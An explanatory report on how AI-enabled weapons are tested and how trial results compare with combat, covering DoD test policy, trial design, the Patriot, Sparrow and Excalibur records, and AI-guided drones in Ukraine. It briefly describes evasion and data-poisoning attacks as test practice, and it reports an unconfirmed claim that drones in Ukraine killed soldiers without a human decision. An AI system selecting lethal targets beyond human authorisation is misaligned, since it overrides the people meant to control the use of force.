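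People outside the company can do much less. US companies must report crashes but not mileage, and of the driverless operators that the IIHS studied, only Waymo published enough data to calculate a crash rate. In June 2025, NHTSA also raised the threshold for reporting minor crashes, so a fall in reports after that date may not mean that safety improved. Teoh and colleagues read and discussed each report, a method they consider unsustainable as fleets grow. If regulators required mileage by city, road type and software version, they could do these calculations themselves and would not have to rely on evidence such as school bus camera footage to discover faults.

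## Designing military trials that resemble combat

Waymo could measure its crash rate by driving millions of miles in normal traffic. A peacetime army has no comparable record of combat use for a new weapon, so it relies on operational tests, in which ordinary troops use the weapon against people playing the enemy.

In the United States, an operational test must judge a weapon's effectiveness, suitability and survivability. For example, a soldier might fly a small attack drone by radio, pick out a vehicle on the video feed, then hand over to a learned tracker that steers the drone into it. The drone is effective if troops can use it to destroy the vehicles they need to. It is suitable if they can carry, charge and repair it and learn to fly it. If the batteries are too heavy to bring along, troops can't use the drone, however well the tracker works. The drone is survivable if it keeps working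 while an enemy jams its radio, shoots at it or attacks its software.

### What US policy asks for

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets out how to judge these qualities in AI-enabled systems. Developers train a model on one set of data, tune it on another, and share a third set with the testers. The testers keep a fourth set to themselves, which must not overlap with the others and must include conditions absent from training.

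Withholding data prevents developers from choosing a model that merely suits the test. Suppose a developer has 20 versions of a tracker, each able to recognise 90 per cent of all vehicles. On a shared set of 200 images, some versions will do better than others by luck. If their errors are independent, the best will score about 94 per cent on average, and the developer will submit that one. On fresh images it will score about 90 per cent. Withheld data become less useful each time developers receive detailed results, because they can adjust their models to them, so the manual calls for the withheld set to grow over time.

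Testers must also attack the model. In an evasion attack, they alter its input, for example by painting a vehicle so that the tracker fails to detect it. In data poisoning, they corrupt its training data. They also query the model repeatedly to find out how it responds, as an enemy could do with a captured drone.

The Department of Defense also wants to know whether users can predict what the system will do, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, and react in time. A trial flown by the manufacturer's best pilots cannot show this. Testers should also measure users' workload and check the instructions and other resources they receive.

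Testing is supposed to continue after troops receive the system. Each programme needs a monitoring plan, a way to detect when incoming data have drifted from the training data, criteria for when to test again, and a way to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. Programmes may not always meet these needs. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten military AI projects. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, and ten is a small sample of the 378 AI uses that the Pentagon had counted by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*.

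### What the rules leave out

The manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It therefore covers a tracker that learned from labelled images, but not a controller that learned to manoeuvre by trial and error in a simulator, like the one in the small interceptor aircraft described earlier. A drone could contain both, and its testers would then have detailed procedures for the tracker but none for the controller.

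A separate policy, Directive 3000.09, applies to autonomous weapons regardless of how they learned. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", as AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports. It also requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. On 5 June 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year. The update was due by 3 September, but no new version appears to have been publicly announced by early December. Trump also ordered standard methods for testing national-security AI within 120 days, so anyone planning a trial should check whether the manual's December 2024 text is still current.

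Britain relies more on the safety case. Its Defence Standard 00-56 requires contractors to supply one, arguing that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. JSP 936, the defence ministry's 2024 rules on AI, covers development and assurance throughout a system's life and makes a senior officer in each defence organisation accountable for using AI responsibly. The US Department of Defense also recommends arguments of this kind in its guidebook on autonomous systems. A learned weapon needs both a safety case, which is good at exposing hazards that nobody has addressed, and withheld test data, which guard against a developer tuning the system to the test.

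### Crossing the conditions

A trial of the attack drone might vary five factors, each with an easier and a harder setting.

| Factor | Easier setting | Harder setting |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming | none | strong, on the drone's control frequencies |
| Heat | below 25°C | above 38°C |
| Terrain | flat | ridges between operator and target |
| Decoys | none | inflatable vehicles among real ones |
| Operator | a year's practice | a week's training |

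Crossing the five factors means flying all 32 (2⁵) combinations. With four flights of each, the trial takes 128 flights. To find the effect of any one factor, the team compares the 64 flights at that factor's easier setting with the 64 at its harder one, so every flight contributes to all five comparisons. A team that started from easy conditions and changed one factor at a time would need six groups of 64, or 384 flights, for the same precision.

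Crossing also reveals factors that are much worse together than separately. In this invented result, each cell has 32 flights.

| | No jamming | Jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced operators | 28 hits (88 per cent) | 24 hits (75 per cent) |
| New operators | 26 hits (81 per cent) | 10 hits (31 per cent) |

Jamming lowers the hit rate by about 13 percentage points for experienced operators and 50 for new operators. A team that tested jamming only with experienced operators, and new operators only without jamming, would have added the two small losses and predicted a hit rate of 69 per cent for new operators under jamming. The actual rate is less than half that. Even with 128 flights, the size of the loss beyond that prediction is uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 9 to 66 points.

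If every flight destroyed an expensive missile, the team could limit itself to the 16 combinations with an even number of harder settings. It could still estimate the effect of each factor and each pair of factors, provided there are no interactions among three or more factors.

The team should randomise the order of the flights as far as it can. It cannot randomise the weather, but spreading the hot flights over several days helps. If they all took place on one windy afternoon, the team could not separate the effects of heat and wind. Each operator should also fly the conditions in a different order, because operators improve with practice.

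The team should count attacks on the wrong vehicles separately. Even if no such attacks occurred in 128 flights, the result would support only the claim that the rate is below about 2.3 per cent.

### Letting the opposing force adapt

Rain doesn't become more frequent because a car handles it badly, but an enemy who finds that decoys work will use more of them.

Suppose either the learned tracker or the operator can steer the drone on its final approach. Jamming cuts the operator's link but barely affects the tracker, whereas decoys fool the tracker more often than the operator. The table gives invented hit rates.

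| | Enemy jams | Enemy uses decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Tracker steers the final approach | 80 per cent | 30 per cent |
| Operator steers throughout | 20 per cent | 70 per cent |

A scripted trial can overstate a method's value in war and miss a better tactic. With jamming on half of the flights and decoys on the other half, the tracker hits 55 per cent of the time and the operator 45, so testers might reasonably recommend the tracker. But an enemy who learns that the drone always uses the tracker will switch entirely to decoys, and the hit rate will fall to 30 per cent. If the troops choose between the two methods at random, half the time each, they will hit 50 per cent of the time whether the enemy uses jamming or decoys. A real enemy may also find a countermeasure that isn't in the table, which is the main reason to let people play the enemy.

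The crossed trial and the free contest do different jobs, so a sensible plan runs the crossed trial first and then the contest:

1. The testers freeze the drone's software and give the opposing force what a real enemy could plausibly get, such as a captured drone, videos of earlier attacks and a fixed budget.
2. The two sides fight a block of flights. The opposing force studies the results and changes its methods before the next block.
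3. The troops may change their tactics too. If the developer retrains the tracker, the testers treat it as a new version.
4. When time runs out or neither side is still improving, the testers run a final block with each side using the best methods it has found.

Suppose the drone hits 26 times in the first block of 32 flights, then 19, 12 and 9 times in the next three blocks. The average is 52 per cent, but the hit rate has fallen from 81 per cent to 28. The testers should report each block separately, along with the time and equipment that the opposing force needed to adapt. If a real enemy would take three months to adapt in the same way, the drone could still be worth buying for those months, or for longer if its developer can respond faster.

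### Recording why each flight failed

Of the 128 flights in the crossed trial, 40 missed. For each miss, the team needs to know what went wrong first. In this example, the logs show the following causes.

| What went wrong first | Flights |
|---|---|
| Radio link lost before the tracker took over | 14 |
| Drone overheated | 6 |
| Battery ran out | 5 |
| Operator missed or misidentified the target | 7 |
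| Tracker lost the target or switched to a decoy | 8 |

The tracker took over in only 96 of the 128 flights, so its failure rate is 8 in 96, or 8.3 per cent. A perfect tracker would have added eight hits, while a radio that never lost its link would have added about 13 if the tracker had done as well on the flights that lost their link as on the others. That assumption is uncertain because flights that lose their link behind ridges may also have harder targets.

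To assign causes like these, the team has to record the drone's video, the tracker's outputs, the operator's commands, signal strength, battery voltage and processor temperature, all on one clock. It also needs an independent record of where every vehicle was. Misses caused by heat are particularly easy to misattribute, because on video they look like tracker errors. A hot processor may slow down, so that the tracker's corrections arrive too late. Replaying the recorded images on a cool processor would show whether the tracker could have followed the target.

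### What a range cannot provide

A test range can provide heat, dust and ridges, but not every condition of combat. The opposing force may have only copies or estimates of the enemy's equipment. Strong jamming can disrupt civilian aircraft and phones nearby, so testers have to limit its power, frequency and timing. They leave some countermeasures switched off because a foreign satellite might record them. Nobody is trying to kill the operators, and they go home after a week or two, so they don't experience months of fatigue and broken supply lines. Trials usually include no civilians, whom a targeting system must not confuse with soldiers.

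Simulation can supply some of the scale that field trials lack. In live, virtual and constructive testing, armies link real troops, people in simulators and computer-generated units in a single exercise, so a commander's network can carry messages from several divisions when only one is in the field. *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) describes one such exercise, Project Convergence Capstone 6. The simulation team could raise or lower the message traffic, but was still working on a fuller model of non-kinetic effects, such as jamming and cyberattack. It hoped to have that model by the next experiment. A network that copes with heavy simulated traffic may therefore still fail when an enemy attacks its links.

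### Project Convergence Capstone 6

The US Army held this ten-day experiment in July 2026 at its National Training Center in California's Mojave Desert. More than 8,500 soldiers of the 4th Infantry Division tried out nearly 100 technologies while fighting the centre's resident opposing force, which was free to choose its own tactics. The main technology was Next Generation Command and Control, a prototype network for sharing data and orders. Borgeson reports that more than 100 assessors collected results in the field.

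Several units also brought small attack and reconnaissance drones. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026), based on four days at the site, gives the fullest public account of how they performed. The drones helped in some fights. One platoon had lost most of its vehicles by the first day, but the survivors used a drone to destroy passing enemy vehicles without exposing themselves. Scouts also had to leave their vehicles less often to look over a ridge.

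Temperatures passed 100°F (38°C), and some drones overheated. An infantryman who flew Anduril's Bolt-M said it had to keep moving because it overheated if it stayed in the air too long. Soldiers laid T-shirts soaked in iced water over hot equipment. A larger drone with water cooling worked day and night, so designers could solve the heat problem.

Ridges, wind and competing radio signals also broke the links between drones and operators. Scouts sometimes carried an antenna uphill to restore the connection, which could have given away their position. When the opposing force used jammers, the video feed broke up until the operators flew the drones higher, out of the jammers' reach. Flying higher might not work against an enemy with stronger jammers or better air defences.

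Anduril advertises a range of more than 12 miles for the Bolt-M, but the infantryman had flown it less than half that far, and other soldiers also kept their drones well within the advertised distances. The soldiers shared the airspace with the rest of the division and had only short periods to fly, so they chose to make more flights over shorter distances, which left the long-range claims largely untested.

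Weight also reduced what the drones could do. On the first day, one team tried to carry a drone's case and 11 batteries to an observation post and arrived exhausted. Afterwards, they took only two batteries. A test that began with a fully equipped drone already at the post would not have revealed this.

The Army kept the vendors out of the training area to see how soldiers managed without them, as they would have to in war. The vendors' absence also made failures harder to explain. When a soldier reported a set-up time of up to ten minutes and a 30-second delay, a spokesperson for Teledyne FLIR, the manufacturer, called the delay "suspect" and pointed out that operators had received very little time to train. Anduril accepted that its Bolt-M drone had overheated and said it was improving the cooling, software and operating procedures. It also said that the drone had been connected to the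 new network, but none of the soldiers DefenseScoop interviewed said theirs was. Time-stamped logs could settle the disagreements over the delay and the network connection.

Senior Army leaders called the event a success on the day it ended and said they expected to send parts of the network to more units. The Army's test command was still working on its results. It was evaluating the network, with feedback on the drones secondary, and said that vendors were fixing problems between events. The event seems to have succeeded as an experiment for finding problems, but it doesn't show that the drones performed well, because the Army published no hit rates or failure counts for them and hadn't given their operators enough practice for a fair test.

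### Drone boats that collided and capsized

In a US Navy test off California in July 2025, an autonomous boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software fault, another autonomous boat hit the stalled boat's side, jumped over its deck and landed back in the water. A few weeks earlier, a support boat was towing an autonomous vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical care.

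An anonymous person with direct knowledge told Reuters, in an investigation carried by TRT World, that both accidents resulted from software failures and human error, including communication breakdowns between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and the two boat makers, Saronic and BlackSea, declined to comment. The Pentagon's innovation unit then paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the vessels. L3Harris stood by the safety of its product, and the pause does not prove that its software was at fault.

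Both accidents happened in situations that a test plan focused on the mission could easily leave out. A test plan should specify what every other boat does when one stops, and crews should physically disconnect a vessel's engine controls before towing it. The Department of Defense points out that removing the human operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

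### Was the learned part to blame?

No public account of the desert experiment or the boat tests attributes a failure to a learned component. Most of the reported problems have more ordinary explanations, but some could involve learned software indirectly.

| Reported problem | Likely source | Evidence that would show whether learned software contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Drone overheats | cooling | processor temperature and the timing of the software's outputs |
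| Video feed breaks up | radio, terrain or jamming | whether automatic tracking continued without the link |
| Troops leave batteries behind | weight | none needed, because the software never ran |
| 30-second delay | unknown: operator, set-up or software | matching time stamps from the drone and its controls |
| Boat accelerates under tow | communication between software systems, and human error | the commands that each system sent and received |

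The desert experiment provides little evidence that the learned parts worked well. Soldiers mostly identified targets themselves from the video, although some drones offered automatic tracking, and DefenseScoop reports no figures for how often that tracking succeeded. If problems with hardware, radios and training end most difficult flights early, the learned parts are rarely tested on their hardest cases. Their failures may become more common once engineers fix the batteries and radios.

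### Speed and independence

The people who run a programme have reasons to want it to pass, so Congress created the independent Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, to oversee the testing of major weapons. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a cut in its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and an end to its contractor support within seven days. Military Times (2026) reports that the number of posts had recovered to 45 by September. Over the same fiscal year, the number of programmes the office oversaw fell from 265 to 173, partly because some had finished testing, merged or been cancelled.

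Even with the shorter list, the number of programmes per civilian post rose from about two to nearly four. The count of posts includes administrative staff and excludes military staff, so the ratio is only a rough guide to workload. The loss of expertise may matter more. Staff told the GAO that they now had to assess weapons outside their fields and pointed to gaps in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that a drone trial has to reproduce accurately. The office also closed a directorate whose responsibilities included emerging technologies, though it added units for cyber and space.

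GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) concludes that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. When the office stopped work on a support contract, its staff had trouble getting test data for about two months. Much of this evidence comes from employees describing cuts to their own office, and GAO did not identify a weapon that reached troops with a fault the office would otherwise have caught. But such a fault might take years to appear, and a smaller office is less likely to find it.

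Hegseth ordered the office to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law, with projected savings of $300 million a year. He later gave a broader reason: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." The argument is that troops who wait years for a well-tested weapon may die for lack of it. A September 2026 memorandum on defences against drones applies the same reasoning. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system. Officials must also accept one another's test results and grant interim approval when tests indicate low or manageable risk.

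Some criticism of slow testing is justified. The GAO found that Pentagon policies for most major weapons spending largely failed to reflect good practices such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting users' feedback throughout. A drone that changes every month needs repeated tests rather than one large test at the end. Skipping a repeat safety review when nothing relevant has changed also saves time and adds little risk.

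But these improvements don't reduce the need for independent testers. Testing every new version takes more of their time, and someone outside the programme still has to hold the withheld data, decide what the opposing force may do and judge disputed failures. By February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on the middle tier of acquisition, a faster purchasing route. Its staff feared that the armed services could use that route to avoid tests required by law. The GAO asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of these programmes.

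A Senate bill would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own authority over operational tests, as National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains. The command could quickly test new versions with the troops who will use them. But it would also be judging systems it had argued for and paid for, so an outside office would still need access to its raw logs and the power to run its own trials.

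## How earlier weapons performed in trials and in combat

After a weapon is used in combat, testers can compare its performance there with its trial results. Most of the well-documented comparisons involve older weapons: the Sparrow missile in Vietnam, the Patriot air-defence system in two wars against Iraq, and GPS-guided shells in Ukraine. These weapons mostly relied on conventional electronics and hand-written software, so only some of the reasons for their failures apply to learned controllers.

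### Reweighting a trial result

A weapon's overall success rate, like a car's failure rate, is an average weighted by how often each condition occurs. Suppose a guided shell hits 90 per cent of the time in clear conditions and 30 per cent under jamming. If a tenth of the shots in its trial face jamming, it scores

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84.

In a war where the enemy jams four-fifths of the shots, the same shell scores

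0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42.

The trial measured the shell correctly, and anyone who knew the two separate rates and expected that much jamming could have forecast the 42 per cent figure.

The forecast depends heavily on the hit rate under jamming, the condition the trial sampled least. If the trial had 100 shots, only ten faced jamming. Three hits in ten give a 95 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 65 per cent for the true rate, so the wartime forecast runs from 23 to 70 per cent even if the rate in clear conditions is exactly 90. Testers who expect heavy jamming should fire far more than a tenth of their shots under it.

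Reweighting fails when combat includes a condition that nobody tested. Suppose a fifth of the wartime shots are fired in clear conditions, half are fired under jamming, and in the other 30 per cent a transmitter sends the shell false positions. The tested conditions contribute 33 percentage points to the overall hit rate. The untested one could add anything from 0 to 30 points, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 33 to 63 per cent, and the trial data cannot narrow that range.

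If a weapon does worse in combat than in the worst condition of its trial, a different mix of the same conditions can't fully explain the drop, because a weighted average of the success rates in those conditions can't be lower than the lowest of them. Unless the drop is due to chance, combat involved something the trial didn't, the weapon or its crews were in a worse state, or people counted success differently.

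### The Sparrow in Vietnam

Naval Air Systems Command's *Report of the Air-to-Air Missile System Capability Review* (1969), often called the Ault report after the captain who led the review, found that American pilots had scored about one kill for every ten attempts to fire an air-to-air missile of any type. For the Sparrow, a radar-guided missile that American fighters fired at other aircraft, the report divided each shot into stages that all had to work.

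| Stage | New missiles in production tests | Fleet firings in the US | Combat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighter's radar system and missile both work | 72% | 37% | 34% |
| Missile's motor fires | 98% | 87% | 75% |
| Crew fires correctly | 99% | 96% | 68% |
| Fuze works | 81% | 73% | 74% |
| Whole shot succeeds | 57% | 23% | 13% |

The bottom row is the product of the four stages. Success fell by a factor of about 2.5 between the production tests and the firings in the United States, and by a further factor of 1.8 in combat. Most of the first drop came from the radar and the missile, and most of the second from crew errors and motors that didn't fire.

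Maintenance and reliability explain much of the first drop. The production tests focused on the missile instead of the whole system and did not reproduce service conditions well. One of the fighter radars ran for only five to ten hours between failures. At one base, its built-in self-test prompted only 20 per cent of repairs and traced the fault to a replaceable part only 18 per cent of the time.

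The crews' results worsened partly because the operational profile had changed. Engineers had optimised the missile for large bombers flying straight at high altitude, but pilots in Vietnam fought small, manoeuvring aircraft at low altitude. They often fired from positions where the missile could not hit, and their cockpits indicated those positions poorly. Crews also had little training, because fighter squadrons had to fly ground-attack missions too and had too few practice missiles and targets. "Crew error" in the table therefore includes mistakes that better design would have prevented.

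The review is fairly credible because the Navy was documenting its own failings. However, its table omits the number of shots, and in combat nobody could tell a radar failure from a missile failure. The causes were also hard to fix, and according to the U.S. Air Force, modest design improvements during the war did not make results significantly better.

### The Patriot in 1991

The Patriot began as a defence against aircraft, and the US Army later modified it to intercept ballistic missiles. *Evaluation of U.S. Army Assessment of Patriot Antitactical Missile Effectiveness* (Hildreth, 1992), written for Congress, reports that the Army described engineering tests of the modified version against missiles as completely successful. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriots engaged about 44 of the roughly 80 Scud missiles that Iraq fired at Israel and Saudi Arabia.

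President Bush claimed that the Patriot missile had succeeded 41 times out of 42 in the Gulf War, according to Time's *Was Gulf War Hardware Oversold?* In *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War*, Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues (1999) showed that the Army later put the success rate at 96 per cent in March 1991, 69 per cent in May and 59 per cent in April 1992. The war was over before the first of these estimates, so the decline came from changes in how the Army scored the same engagements.

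The GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1992) found strong evidence of a kill, such as a disabled Scud with Patriot fragments in it, in about 9 per cent of Patriot engagements. In another 16 per cent, the evidence was weaker, such as radar data showing that the Patriot had come close. These figures are not estimates of the success rate, because a Patriot may have destroyed a Scud without leaving evidence. The GAO concluded that nobody could know the rate with any precision.

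The Army had collected too little data. Crews did not routinely run recorders with the Patriot, apparently because they feared the devices would cause malfunctions. To save radar data, an operator had to press a button during the attack, and Hildreth found printouts of this data for only about 20 per cent of the warhead kills that the Army claimed. In Saudi Arabia, a single engineer inspected the damage from about a third of the engagements, days or weeks later, when people had often filled in the craters. The Army also counted an engagement as a success if the Scud was diverted and did no significant damage in the defended area, although a Scud can miss or fail to explode on its own.

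Theodore Postol, a physicist at MIT, and George Lewis analysed television footage of 33 intercept attempts in *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War* (1993). They had found no convincing evidence that a Patriot destroyed any warhead, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *New US House Committee Report Will Say Patriot Missile Failed*. In one sequence that Postol (1992) described to Congress, a Patriot appeared to hit a piece of a fuel tank while the warhead flew on and exploded on the ground.

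Experts whom the GAO (1992) consulted objected that such footage was too poor in quality, and showed too little depth, to establish whether a Patriot had hit. Sullivan and colleagues, a panel of physicists, found the technical objections "largely wanting" and concluded that the video evidence clearly contradicted the Army's scores. In a later reply, Stein, Kantelis and Zimmerman disputed the criteria for calling an engagement a failure. They considered the case for failure strongest where the Patriot's fireball never overlapped the Scud in the picture, and only 4 of the 29 events had been scored as failures on that basis.

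Patriot's success rate against Scuds seems most likely to have been low, though the public evidence does not support an exact figure. Israeli investigators reportedly collected damage data faster and more systematically than the Americans, and Israel's wartime defence minister and military chief of staff later said that Patriots had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel.

Part of the problem was that the Scuds, which Iraq had lengthened to increase their range, typically broke up as they re-entered the atmosphere, so the warhead fell erratically among debris. If the Army's test targets had stayed in one piece, even a perfect test record would have been little evidence of performance against missiles that broke up.

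On 25 February 1991, a Patriot battery at Dhahran failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 Americans. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) explains that a software fault made the tracking less accurate the longer the system ran. After more than 100 hours of running, the battery looked for the Scud in the wrong place. Two weeks earlier, Army officials had received Israeli data showing a loss of accuracy. How long a system runs without a restart is part of its operational profile, and a thousand one-hour tests could all miss a fault like this.

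### The Patriot in 2003

In the 2003 Iraq war, Patriots engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, judged eight of the engagements successes and the ninth a probable success. None of the nine missiles caused damage or deaths. An improved version of the 1991 interceptor was used in most of the engagements, and its combat record was about as good as the perfect test record the Army had claimed for its predecessor.

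The evidence was also better than in 1991, because other sensors observed eight of the engagements well enough to confirm them. Still, nine successes out of nine show with 95 per cent confidence only that the success rate was above 72 per cent. The targets were also easier in some ways, since they were relatively slow and did not break up.

In the same war, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three crew members. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review for the Army Research Laboratory, reports that these were 2 of the 11 engagements by US Patriot units, or 18 per cent. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the rate was only about one shootdown per 20,500 sorties. The share of engagements was still high because there were thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. At the same rate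 per sortie, a trial with 500 friendly flights would have had a 98 per cent chance of ending without a shootdown.

Several operational tests had nevertheless revealed the underlying problem, which was that the Patriot sometimes misclassified what it was tracking. Developers assumed that the operators would catch these mistakes, but according to Hawley, nobody tested that assumption. The system that identifies friendly aircraft by radio had also performed poorly in many exercises.

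The British inquiry into the Tornado's loss, Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found several causes that had to coincide:

- The Patriot's software classified the descending Tornado as a missile that homes on radars. Its criteria were very broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not just those that Iraq had.
- The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the crew did not know about.
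- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
- The rules of engagement allowed the crew to fire in self-defence, and its training had taught it to react quickly and trust the system.

The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. It put the crew's decision time at about a minute, but Hawley puts it at less than ten seconds. A better-trained crew might have had time to question the software in a minute, but probably not in ten seconds. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles had also weakened operators' ability to keep track of aircraft.

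The Army later tested new software meant to fix many of these problems. Hawley reports that simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in that test, partly because the crews' training had again fallen short.

### GPS-guided shells in Ukraine

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that uses GPS to steer towards a set of coordinates. In its 2014 operational test in Arizona, 97 per cent of the shells worked reliably and half landed within 2 metres of the aim point, according to *Excalibur Increment 1b M982E1* (2014), a report by DOT&E, the Pentagon's independent test office. The shell met its accuracy requirement of 10 metres with and without GPS jamming. DOT&E also judged from combat reports that troops had used earlier versions effectively in Iraq and Afghanistan, though it gave no hit rate.

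According to Kyiv Post, Ukraine's military studied nearly 3,000 Excalibur shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023 and found that the hit rate fell from 55 per cent in January to 6 per cent in August. It blamed Russian jamming. The Japan Times (2024) reports that the military stopped using the shells because of the problem.

The 97 per cent from the trial and the 55 per cent from combat measure different things. A shell that lands on its coordinates counts as reliable and accurate in a trial, but in war it misses if the coordinates are wrong or the target has moved. The fall from 55 to 6 per cent is better evidence of a real change, since both figures come from the same assessment. But crews fired far fewer shells in the later months, and observers did not see many of them land, according to a Washington Post investigation carried by the Sun Journal. If, for example, observers saw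 6 hits in 100 shots but could not see where 30 of the shells fell, the true hit rate could be anywhere from 6 to 36 per cent.

Excalibur had passed its trial under jamming, so a larger share of jammed shots in Ukraine cannot explain a hit rate near 6 per cent. The jamming in the war was probably very different in kind or strength from the jamming in the trial. Ukraine may also have fired older versions of the shell. Testers should therefore record the jammer's power, frequency, position and method, and forecast performance only for jamming similar to what they tested.

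Results for other weapons in the Ukrainian assessments show how quickly such performance can change. GPS-guided JDAM bombs arrived in February 2023 and became less accurate within weeks. The manufacturer delivered a more resistant version in May, but Russia strengthened its countermeasures and the hit rate reached its lowest point in July. The rate was still above 60 per cent for much of the year. The smaller GBU-39 bomb hit almost 90 per cent of the time despite the jamming, but the same bomb proved ineffective when adapted for launch from the ground.

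These figures warrant some caution because they come from confidential reports that Ukrainian officials discussed partly to draw attention to their army's needs. However, the same officials said that the United States stopped supplying Excalibur because of its high failure rate.

### Which causes carry over to learned controllers

No standard factor converts a trial result into a combat forecast. The Sparrow's success rate fell by a factor of more than four between production tests and combat, Excalibur's fell ninefold during a single campaign, and the Patriot of 2003 intercepted missiles about as well as its test record suggested. A tester has to determine which causes of such declines apply to the weapon being tested. Rocket motor failures are irrelevant to a trained network, but most of the other causes found here also apply to learned controllers, though some work differently.

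| Cause of the gap | Example | What changes with a learned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Operational profile | Sparrow against small fighters | Performance between tested conditions is harder to predict |
| Enemy countermeasures | Jamming of Excalibur | The enemy can also use decoys or paint to mislead a trained network |
| Maintenance | Failing fighter radars | A dirty or badly calibrated camera produces unfamiliar inputs, even though the software has not worn out |
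| Training | Patriot crews who trusted the software | Operators cannot learn a written rule that tells them when to doubt it |
| Rules of engagement | Firing on the Tornado in self-defence | The rules must allow for errors that nobody can list in advance |
| How people count success | Patriot in 1991 | Reviewers need the controller's inputs and outputs as well as the result |

Hawley argues that the Patriot is a useful guide to future systems because automation gradually turned its operators into supervisors. CNAS's *Patriot Wars* (2017) similarly suggests that the US military can draw on decades of experience with automation as it adopts more autonomous weapons. The comparison is fair for operator behavior, since a crew can trust a hand-written classifier too much as easily as a learned one.

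After the Tornado was lost, investigators could read the Patriot's classification criteria, see that they were too broad and recommend narrower ones. To correct a trained classifier, developers would instead have to retrain it on more examples of descending friendly aircraft and check that it still recognised enemy missiles.

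## What combat data show about AI-guided drones

The war in Ukraine has produced the first large body of combat evidence about weapons with learned guidance. The evidence is hard to use because crews record hits more reliably than misses, and most published hit rates omit the number of launches.

### What the software does and what people decide

In Ukraine, a pilot typically flies a small attack drone by radio while watching video from its camera. If the drone has a learned tracker, like the one in the earlier trial example, the pilot marks a vehicle and the tracker steers the drone into it, even if jamming breaks the radio link during the approach.

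The Washington think tank CSIS interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officers and Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Its report, *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, describes two other common functions. Navigation software keeps the drone on course when jamming blocks GPS. Target recognition software picks out likely vehicles in the video, on average from about 1 kilometre away in combat, compared with 300 metres in earlier versions. Manufacturers sell these functions as small modules that fit many kinds of drone. They train small models on small datasets so that they can update them quickly and run them on cheap chips.

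People still choose the area a drone attacks, and usually the target. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says an operator should first guide the weapon to the area, because an error during a 200-kilometre autonomous flight could send it towards friendly troops or civilians. Interceptors, which attack other drones, are more automated. Chomsky's *Ukraine scales autonomous interceptor drones able to engage Shahed-type UAVs* describes one that automates 95 per cent of an interception, though the operator still selects the target and orders the attack. Another, the Octopus, needs no approval for each interception, according to The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*. Its targets carry no people, but it would still have to avoid friendly aircraft.

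Human approval may also be a weak safeguard in practice. Ukraine's Avengers software, which searches drone and camera footage for targets, flags up to 12,000 targets a week, or about one every 50 seconds around the clock. If 1 per cent of these were wrong, reviewers would have to catch 120 errors a week. The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted staff may approve whatever the software recommends.

AI guidance was rare for much of the war. In early 2024, Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn't* reported that AI guidance had made no measurable difference for either side after four months at the front. Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones that Ukraine built. By September 2026, successful AI-guided strikes had grown tenfold since January, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and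 Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*. The hit rate would be unchanged if Ukraine had also launched ten times as many AI-guided drones.

### Reports of attacks without a human decision

Ukraine openly tests drones that complete an attack after a person has chosen the target, and buys them in large numbers, so the evidence that drones do this is strong. There is much weaker evidence that drones have chosen people to kill.

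Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) retells the most specific report, which appeared in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, claims that around mid-2024, near the town of Chasiv Yar, ten drones cut their communications, searched for targets and killed Russian soldiers without a human decision. Ukraine has not confirmed the claim, and its official position is that it fields no such weapons.

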